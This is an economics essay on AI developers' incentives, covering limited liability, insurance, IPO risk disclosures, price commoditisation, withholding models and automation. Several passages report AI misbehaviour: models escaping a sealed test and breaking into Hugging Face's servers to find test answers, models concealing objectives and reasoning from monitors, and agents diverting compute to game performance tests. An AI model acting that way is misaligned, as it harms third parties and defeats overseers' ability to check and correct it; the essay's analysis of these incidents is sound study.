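| Harm | Most the owners can lose | Owners' share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $1 trillion | 20% |
| $50 trillion | $1 trillion | 2% |

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it might cause. An ordinary accident could do more harm than a start-up worth $50 million can pay for, while only an enormous one would exceed what the largest developers can pay.

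Some shareholders would lose more than their stake in the developer. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every other listed company, and the disaster would also reduce the value of those other companies by $15 trillion. The fund's share of the gain is $3 billion and its share of the loss is $160 billion, so at a 2% risk its expected loss is about $0.3 billion. The fund should oppose the project, but it may be unable to stop it because shareholders don't usually vote on which models a company trains.

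### The harms a developer feels

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customer trust.

Losing customers could quickly hurt a developer. If customers who provide a tenth of Anthropic's revenue left after an accident, the company would lose $1.7 billion in sales every three months at its third-quarter rate. Serving those customers costs about 15 cents per dollar of sales, so quarterly profit would fall by about $1.4 billion, more than half of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter.

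Lawsuits can be expensive when the victims know who harmed them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which equaled about eight days of the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. These give it a strong reason to avoid harming those parties.

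Strangers harmed by an AI system have a weaker claim against its developer. In February 2026, National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* described competing views of how, or even whether, liability standards should apply to AI tools. A developer can't easily estimate what an accident would cost if nobody knows what a court would decide.

New regulation often applies to a whole industry, so the firm that provoked it bears only part of the cost. If an accident led to rules that cost each of five developers $2 billion, the one responsible would pay a fifth of the total and be at no disadvantage to its rivals.

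A government can also single out one developer, sometimes for reasons other than carelessness. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reports that President Trump said in February he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow certain uses, including fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

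Anthropic also warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure how well aligned they are.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence of what the company expects. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But warning investors about a danger makes it harder for them to sue later, which encourages companies to list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

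The warnings also go to investors, who can lose only what they invested. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, because Anthropic’s includes little about the risks to everyone else.

### Can prices restrain an AI agent?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies a market force that acts on AI agents. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy of many small firms. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing power, *A*. The agent uses part of it, *a*, for useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task the owner did not authorise. For example, a coding agent might spend computing power on passing its performance tests without delivering the software the owner wanted. The owner knows the agent's goal but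 can't enforce how it uses the computing power.

The agent chooses *b* to make this sum as large as possible:

*m* × (profit from useful work) + (score from the unauthorised task)

Here *m* is the share of profits the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. Each extra unit the agent diverts raises the score by less than the one before, so the agent stops when one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score.

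The more computing power agents divert from useful work, the more profitable the remaining useful work becomes, because firms want fewer workers alongside the agents and wages fall. In Pinter's main example, output is proportional to useful computing power raised to the power 0.2. If all the agents diverted half of their computing power, output would fall by only 13%, but an extra unit of useful computing would be worth 74% more. An agent that gives any weight to profit would then have more reason to return to useful work. If the chance of disaster were fixed, this process would always lead to a single outcome.

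But in the model, diversion also raises the chance of a common loss, which destroys part of everyone's output. If *X* is the total amount that agents divert, this chance is 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*), where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. One firm's agent can damage another firm's systems, or a failure can spread through systems that many firms share. When a common loss becomes more likely, the expected profit from useful work falls, while the agent's score on the unauthorised task stays the same. The agent then diverts more, which raises the risk further.

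This feedback can produce two stable outcomes, or equilibria, from the same agents and machines. The figures below follow from the equations in Pinter's example.

| Equilibrium | Computing power diverted | Chance of common loss | Output before any loss (no diversion = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 3% | 14% | 99 |
| High diversion | 87% | 99% | 66 |

A third solution, at 35%, is unstable because a small change in what agents expect moves them further from it. The example is deliberately extreme, with a common loss that destroys 99% of output. It also depends on the score being safer than the profit, because the feedback would disappear if a disaster reduced both by the same proportion.

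### Too much AI in one sector, too little in another

Pinter then lets firms decide how much computing power to install. In an economy with one sector, they install too much. When all firms expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more. This makes a common loss more likely, which harms everyone directly and leads agents to divert even more. Each firm ignores these effects because its contribution to them is tiny. In one example, firms install 1 unit each when 0.86 would be best for people overall.

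These firms correspond to a developer's customers. If Pinter is right, they will buy too much AI even when each understands its own agent perfectly, and the developer would see no sign of the problem in its sales.

The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose one makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and people want both together. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of computing power in one sector and only 0.25% in the other. Slightly expanding the sector with less diversion reduces total diversion and makes people better off, so the market had installed too little AI there.

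A tax on AI computing power could therefore raise or lower welfare. In the example, a small tax on the badly behaved sector raises it, as does an equal tax on both sectors, but a tax on the well-behaved sector alone lowers it. If customers can easily replace one product with the other, the case for expansion disappears, because a shortage of software no longer raises its price enough.

Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for work it hasn't done. But if every firm checks more, useful production grows, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the improvement. Pinter finds that moving a little money from computing power to checks raises welfare, even where extra checks alone would not.

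Pinter had no measurements of how much real agents divert, so he asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for estimates. Each gave three sets for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of computing power and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Multiplying each chance by the share of income lost gives an average loss of between 0.01% and 0.24% of a year's output. All 12 sets produce a single outcome with little diversion, and the feedback from common risk adds almost nothing.

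That is reassuring only if the models' guesses are good, and the models may be bad at estimating how AI systems misbehave. As Pinter points out, low diversion was mostly an assumption supplied by the models rather than a result of the calculation. The models also produced 36 alternative scenarios, two of which imply a 68% and an 83% chance of a common loss. The exercise helps identify which quantities are worth measuring, but it doesn't show how well prices discipline agents now.

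### When insurance makes firms careful

Insurance could make a developer take account of harm that would otherwise fall on strangers, because the firm would have to pay for the risk up front and could lower its premium by reducing that risk. In the limited liability example, an insurer covering the full $50 trillion loss at a 2% risk would have to charge at least $1 trillion to break even, and the owners would abandon the project. If they found a way to reduce the risk to 0.1%, the premium could fall to $50 billion and the project would be worth doing.

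But the owners wouldn't choose to buy this policy. Without it, they have a 2% chance of losing $1 trillion, an average loss of $20 billion, so they have no reason to pay fifty times that for insurance. Limited liability makes them undervalue insurance for the same reason it makes them undervalue precautions.

Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. This problem is called moral hazard. Insurers respond by making the client pay part of each loss, monitoring its conduct, charging more for riskier behaviour and refusing claims for losses caused by gross negligence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation of their clients. Others have charged too little in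 order to win business, or encouraged clients to avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information.

Catastrophes are especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, worth $100 million, and set its premiums accordingly. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one fault affects them all at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion when the fault occurs. It also has no history of such events from which to estimate the 1%.

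Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to EconoTimes, the company also thought insurers might lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Other companies may also have gaps in their cover, and after OpenAI's incident in July, the law firm Vorys advised lawyers to check their clients' cyber, professional liability and directors' policies.

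*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, ideally as a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then lose money from the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want the other developers inspected. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it set up only for itself, because its owners would still bear the risk. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that underwrites AI risks and might benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

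A mutual would not remove the limit on liability. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could pay at most $5 trillion between them, a tenth of the harm in the example, and a disaster that large would probably reduce their value. The stronger argument for a mutual is that its inspectors might prevent some accidents. Even an insurer that could never pay for a catastrophe might refuse cover to a developer that tested dangerous models carelessly. This would work only if the law stopped developers from operating without cover.

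### What the incidents of 2026 cost

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had left a sealed test environment. They had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic also disclosed hacking incidents during its security evaluations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

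Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but bore its first costs, a clear example of an externality. Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that the company believed for five days that it was under criminal attack. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to the police.

Hugging Face also didn't know whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward. A victim can't sue a developer it can't identify, so liability depends partly on developers admitting what their systems did. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) praised OpenAI's openness. If many customers had left because of the admission, the next developer might have been tempted to say nothing.

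In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Whitford, 2026, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*). On 29 September, a public-interest law group sued the company in California, alleging that it had known hundreds of its agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants the court to prevent another hack, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

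It isn't clear whether existing law covers such cases. Clyde & Co thought it too early to say whether anyone had broken American computer crime law. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identified a possible gap in a 1990 act that predates autonomous agents. The act may not make it a crime to release a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness.

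The incident had no obvious effect on OpenAI's sales, which grew faster in the third quarter than in the second. Some customers may still have left. A 5% loss of sales would mean that revenue was $10 billion instead of about $10.5 billion, and an outsider couldn't detect that difference from the total, especially when the company was also cutting prices.

Anthropic's growth did slow in the same quarter, but Mowshowitz mainly blamed the quality of its models and didn't mention the incidents as a cause. He estimated that prediction markets lowered their valuation of Anthropic by about 4% in response to the revenue figures.

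The incidents also didn't stop Anthropic from seeking a much higher valuation. In May, before the summer's disclosures, investors valued the company at $965 billion in a funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By the autumn it hoped for $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, at least 55% more. Investors had heard about the danger. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interviewer remarked that hardly a week seemed to pass without news of an AI model going rogue.

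Customers may have stayed because the incidents didn't happen to them. OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test, not while working for a customer, so businesses using ChatGPT had little reason to think their own data had become less safe. Some buyers might have taken the break-in as proof that the models were very capable, though there is no good evidence that they did.

A high valuation also doesn't mean investors think a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity. An investor who avoids AI shares and buys government bonds is no better off if that happens, so the danger gives her no reason to prefer the bonds. Pinter's model gives a similar result for smaller disasters. After a loss that hits everyone, dividends are lower, but each dollar matters more because people have less income. With the preferences he assumes, these effects cancel,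 so for a given level of output the price of a claim on dividends doesn't depend on the risk.

If an accident would threaten one company but leave the rest of the economy intact, investors can avoid the loss by buying something else, so they should pay less for that company's shares. A developer's share price can therefore fall because of a likely $10 billion lawsuit but barely respond to the possibility of a far worse accident that would damage the whole economy.

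### Visible faults and rare disasters

Competition encourages developers to prevent accidents that harm their own customers. Suppose one coding agent deletes a database by mistake in one job in 1,000, and a rival's does so in one in 10,000. A company that runs 20,000 jobs a year will lose about 20 databases with the first agent and two with the second. If each loss costs $5,000, it is worth paying up to $90,000 a year more for the safer agent. The agent's developer can spend that money on the safety work.

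Suppose one developer has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and its rival has a one-in-10,000 chance. After ten years, there is about a 99% chance that neither has caused one, in which case customers couldn't tell from their records which was safer. Even a customer who knew would gain little by paying extra for the safer one's product, since nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

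Competition can make this neglect worse. Research on preventing catastrophes costs a lot before it yields anything, and rivals may copy the results. A developer that funds it pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, while a rival can spend the same money on a faster release, as in the NBER race model.

A disaster at one company would also damage the reputation of the others. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. If a similar AI accident cost five developers $20 billion each in lost sales, the one responsible would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss. The other four would have good reason to want it to be careful, but they might have no way to force it to be without an agreement, an insurer or a regulator.

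Fixing visible faults to win customers can also reduce the risk of rare disasters. Customers want agents that stay within their permissions, and the controls that keep an agent out of a customer's payroll files may also keep it out of other people's servers. The July incident gave developers and governments a warning without causing a disaster. If most catastrophes would be larger versions of faults people have already seen, commercial pressure could prevent many of them.

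Market pressure would help much less if the danger came from models that behaved well until they had an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic has warned that some models conceal their objectives, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss. A developer that trained a model until testers found no more faults might have removed the faults or taught the model to hide them, and customers would be equally satisfied either way.

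Commercial pressure is weakest for models that customers never use. One of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, and the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. Customers could not compare that model with a safer one or cancel a subscription to it. Pressure to test it more carefully had to come from OpenAI's managers and staff, or from insurers, courts and governments.

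## Could a developer keep the profits of a general system?

A developer must release a model to earn money from customers, but the model may earn well for only a few months. Suppose an agent that costs $4,000 a year to run can do the work of a clerk who costs $80,000. A developer with the only such agent could charge nearly $80,000. If a second developer offered an equally good one, each could win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price would fall toward $4,000. The employer would then save about $76,000 a year, though if its competitors bought agents too, it would probably have to pass much of that on to its own customers.

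At $4,000, neither developer would recover its training costs. This is the commoditisation argument. The price falls that far only if buyers see the two agents as interchangeable and each developer has enough computing power to serve the other's customers.

### How fast prices fall

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

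The price of a newly reached level of AI performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter. At that rate, something that costs $1 would cost 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. Two years later, the price is still falling by 32% a quarter. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer for the faster initial drop is that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down.

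Profits can hold up when prices fall, because the cost of running the models has been falling too. OpenAI made both models in the example, and its profit margin on the second may have been as large as on the first.

Studies using other methods also find slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the list prices of hundreds of models with their capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can buy access to models from almost every developer.

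| Measure | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score | Roodman and Bye | 92% |
| List price for a given capability, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | 71% |
| List price for a given capability | Zhu | 40% |
| List price of the same model over time | Zhu | 7% |

The first figure roughly applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and the last to one who never switches. Zhu found no further decline between January and July 2026. Zhu also couldn't establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but the data on tasks were limited.

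Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, but they do lose customers. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explains almost none of the decline. The share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but it doesn't decline in translation.

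OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, so these rates are probably too high for a bank that has spent months testing a model. A model can also lose market share without losing revenue if the market is growing. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so models still on sale at the end of that year earned roughly as much as they had at the start.

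### Open-weight rivals and copying

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a premium. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far each major open-weight model lagged by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached its score. When the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

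Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Public benchmarks may understate the lag, since developers can train for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Raschka adds that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

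Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a chatbot called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200,000 at $10 per million tokens. The rival still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, but it avoids much of the cost of finding out what good answers look like.

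OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, which was one reason the Stanford team allowed only non-commercial use of Alpaca. Anthropic's terms contain a similar ban. Such terms probably work best against companies that have a reputation to protect and can easily be sued. They are much less effective against a rival that buys access through other people's accounts or operates in a country whose courts won't enforce them. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models, but anyone could already download DeepSeek's model by then.

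### Why the leaders still earn money

If AI systems were fully commoditised, developers would charge little more than the cost of serving customers. But Anthropic spent only about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of sales in the first half of 2026, and its revenue kept growing in the third quarter.

Many buyers pay extra for the best model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same capability. Yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, at $1.86 per million compared with $0.23 for open ones, according to data cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

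The share of traffic going to closed models from the four leading American developers then fell quickly, to 23% by July 2026, although their total use was still rising. Their share of spending must have fallen by much less. If prices had stayed at 2025 levels and every other model had been sold at the open-model price, that 23% of tokens would still have brought in about 70% of the revenue.

The newsletter Interconnects suggests that buyers keep paying for the best closed models because these models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the leading developers are themselves lowering the price of older capabilities, which leaves open models less room to undercut them. Open models also offer a smaller discount among the most capable systems. Mozilla's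 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on one index and cost 60% as much.

Developers may also gain little by starting a price war. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That estimate comes from comparing different models, some of which cost more because they are better, so it probably understates how buyers respond to a price cut. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Even then, revenue stays about the same while the cost of serving customers rises.

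Scarce computing power also keeps prices up. Demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If two developers can each handle 50 million tasks a day and customers want 120 million, neither gains by undercutting the other, because both are already at full capacity. If both doubled their capacity, 80 million tasks a day of it would go unused, and each would have a reason to cut prices to win more work.

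Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly because fixed costs are so high that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. OpenRouter's figures partly fit this view. The ten best-selling models account for 88% of the revenue in a typical week, but Demirer and colleagues found that the leaders change often and that no single model dominates every use.

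A developer can keep its customers when a model's sales fall, if they move to its next model. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of the money spent on OpenRouter. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its next model, although rivals released comparable models in the same weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than any one model's share of revenue.

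But the developer has to keep paying for new models to keep its customers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if 60 cents of each dollar of sales is left after serving costs, a model that cost $1 billion to build will only repay that cost if, one month after launch, it is selling at a rate of about $3 billion a year. A developer can therefore earn a high margin on each sale and still get a poor return on the model. They calculate that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough after serving costs to cover the value its models lost, unless OpenAI's spending on free users is left out. That result depends on fairly pessimistic assumptions about how quickly a developer's know-how goes out of date.

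### Selling a model or keeping it

Selling a model brings in revenue and shows the developer where it fails in real work, but rivals can study the model, distil it or use it to write their own code. Some customers are also competitors, such as a start-up whose coding assistant runs on the developer's model and competes with the developer's own.

A developer that sells a model can still use it for research. The only benefits of withholding it are that the developer keeps the computing power customers would have used and rivals lose whatever help the model would have given them. If a model would earn $2 billion a month after serving costs, withholding it for six months costs $12 billion. If the freed chips bring the next model forward by a month and rivals fall half a month further behind, the developer's lead grows by a month and a half. Withholding the model is then profitable if each extra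 month of lead is worth more than $8 billion.

As AI gets better at AI research, both benefits should increase. If withholding the model added six months to the developer's lead instead, each month would have to be worth only $2 billion. But a withheld model also goes out of date. If an open-weight rival matches it after four months, the developer may have missed most of the time when it could have charged a premium.

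A developer can also sell a model but keep the best version or the fastest service for its own products, which economists call vertical foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this choice and predicts that OpenAI will give its own products moderately better service than it sells to others, partly because ChatGPT subscriptions supplied about two thirds of its revenue in early 2026. Many of the paper's inputs are judgements, so its analysis describes OpenAI's incentive rather than its behaviour.

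### The models withheld in 2026

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios) that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain.

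The sources gave two main technical reasons. The first is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it.

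Some staff think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. This could also suit developers commercially, because they could sell a proof or a drug design without letting rivals query the model that produced it.

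None of the reasons Mills reports is commercial. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, so they evidently thought release would be more profitable. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that uses a dangerous model only for its own research still runs the risk, and it gives up the revenue it would earn from releasing the model.

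Developers sometimes withhold models for reasons other than danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic used a model it called Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but described it as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell. Developers can also withhold only some of a model's abilities. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but offer its strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

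### Paying for the computing power

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that this spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Much of the company's future spending is already fixed, because it owes cloud providers at least $475 billion whether or not it uses the chips.

These commitments make it hard to keep a model internal for long. A developer that owes $40 billion a year for chips might have sales of $60 billion a year from its current models. If it kept its next models for itself, and sales of the old ones halved every six months, its sales would fall to a rate of $30 billion a year after six months, which is less than it owes for chips.

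Investors' money can cover the gap for a while. The $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October would pay for more than three years of computing at the third-quarter rate, even with no sales. If the spending kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last about 15 months.

Spending commitments could also make commoditisation worse. A developer that has to pay for its chips anyway gains from selling their use at any price above the small extra cost of running them. While chips are scarce, it doesn't need to sell so cheaply. But if several developers opened new data centres just as demand slowed, they could all cut prices to try to pay for them.

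### Does a short lead discourage building?

A developer that expects rivals to catch up quickly has less to gain from a new model but also less time to waste. For example, a model might cost $8 billion to build and earn $3 billion a month until rivals match it, then nothing. The table shows the developer's profit, in billions of dollars, if rivals match the model four or 24 months after its planned launch.

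| Launch | Rivals match it after 4 months | Rivals match it after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 4 | 64 |
| One month late | 1 | 61 |
| Two months late | −2 | 58 |

Each month of delay costs $3 billion whether the developer's lead is short or long. But a two-month safety review turns a profit into a loss when the lead is short, and takes less than a tenth of the profit when it is long. To keep its income, the developer with the short lead also has to regain its lead every four months, while the other could wait two years.

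On these figures, a lead of less than about 2.7 months (8 divided by 3) would never repay the cost, so nobody who cared only about profit would build the model. The 93-day lag that Raschka measured isn't much longer than that, but real models keep earning after an open-weight rival matches them, so the true threshold is probably lower. Followers are easier to discourage. A firm that expected to arrive two months after the leader would stay out of the race in the first column unless it had another reason to build. Amazon, for instance, may profit from an open-weight model by renting out the computers that run it.

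Expected commoditisation therefore seems to reduce the number of developers at the frontier and speed up those that remain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly argues that a small lead makes it hard to profit from a fixed level of capability, so companies have to keep improving their models or compete on other services. Under the second option, a developer can keep customers with software that fits their business, which doesn't require a more dangerous model.

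Whether developers are hurrying too much depends on which effects are counted. Zhang and colleagues calculate that developers invest too little for society's good, because users receive most of the benefit of better models and developers can't charge for it. Their calculation leaves out accidents. If better models also bring a serious risk of harm to outsiders, developers could be investing too much even though they keep only a small part of the gains.

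The argument from commoditisation is weakest for a developer that expects AI research to widen its lead over its rivals. Such a developer would have reason to spend heavily on building a general system first, even if every model it had sold so far had lost its price premium within months.

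## Could automation remove a developer's customers or displace its owners?

Even a developer that keeps its lead needs customers with money to spend, and its owners need to be able to control the company and collect its profits. Automation could shrink the wages that pay for most of what businesses sell, and AI systems or the state could end up making decisions that owners and managers make now. These threats are further off than price competition or lawsuits, and developers have done less to guard against them.

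### Why firms automate when all of them lose sales

Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers. Automating a job saves a firm 30, but the worker who loses it spends 50 less, spread equally across all ten firms. The firm that automates loses 5 in sales, so it gains 25 overall. The other nine lose 45 between them, leaving the group 20 worse off.

If every firm automates one job, each saves 30 but loses 50 in sales, leaving it 20 worse off. But a firm that doesn't automate while the other nine do loses 45. Each firm therefore does better by automating, whatever the others do, even if it foresees the outcome exactly. A monopolist would lose the full 50 itself, so it would keep the worker.

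Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas turn this reasoning into a general model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). Identical firms simultaneously choose what share of their jobs to automate. AI does each job as well as a person for less money, though each further job is harder to automate. Workers spend part of their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover only part of their pay. In the basic version, wages are fixed and owners spend nothing on these products.

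Let *s* be the saving per job, *ℓ* the spending lost per job, *N* the number of firms and *k* a measure of how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the share that would maximise the firms' total profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Neither share can go below 0 or above 1. In one of the paper's illustrations, with the wage set at 1, *s* is 0.7, *ℓ* is 0.35, *k* is 1 and there are seven firms. They automate 65% of jobs, although 35% would maximise their total profit. By the paper's profit equation, automating 35% of jobs would raise each firm's profit by about 6% of its original wage bill compared with no automation, while automating 65% raises it by less than 2% of that wage bill.

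More productive AI makes the excess worse in this model. Each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals by producing more than they do, but when all the firms expand together, none of them gains sales from the others. The paper adds that prices would also fall, so each dollar would buy more. It doesn't claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

The model doesn't include an AI developer. But if the cost of AI is the price a developer charges, the developer sells 86% more when its customers automate 65% of jobs instead of 35%. The trap its customers are in therefore increases the developer's revenue, at least until the customers run short of money.

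In the ten-firm example, cheaper AI could turn the group's loss into a gain. Suppose the worker earned 60 and the AI costs 30, so automating the job saves 30. If competition between developers pushed the AI's price down to 5, the saving would rise to 55, and the firms as a group would gain 5 from each job they automated. The worker would be no better off. In the paper's model, though, firms would still automate too much. If AI cost nothing in the seven-firm illustration, the best share for the firms to automate would rise from 35% to 65%, but they would automate 95%, leaving the gap unchanged at 30 percentage points.

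### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies in their model. The table applies them to the ten-firm example, with invented rates.

| Policy | Effect on a firm that automates one job | Does it remove the excess? |
|---|---|---|
| The same basic income for everyone | Sales rise whether or not the firm automates, so it still gains 25 | No |
| A 20% tax on profits | The gain falls from 25 to 20 | No |
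| A voluntary agreement not to automate | A firm that breaks it still gains 25 | No |
| Retraining that restores half the lost spending | The firm gains 27.5 and the other nine lose 22.5 | Partly |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Some profit returns as spending, so the firm bears more of the loss it causes | Partly |
| A tax of 45 on each automated job | The gain of 25 becomes a loss of 20 | Yes |

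The last tax works because it equals the loss of 45 that falls on the other nine firms. It would be hard to administer, since the government would have to know how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad. Retraining could also reverse the problem. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, automation would increase every firm's sales, and firms would automate too little.

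The paper presents all this as a weakness in how markets work and says that layoffs have not yet reached the scale or speed that would reveal it. It gives examples of companies moving that way, such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's head, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The sign of this weakness would be falling profits at firms that were laying off many workers, because cost-cutting normally raises profits.

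### What could replace wages

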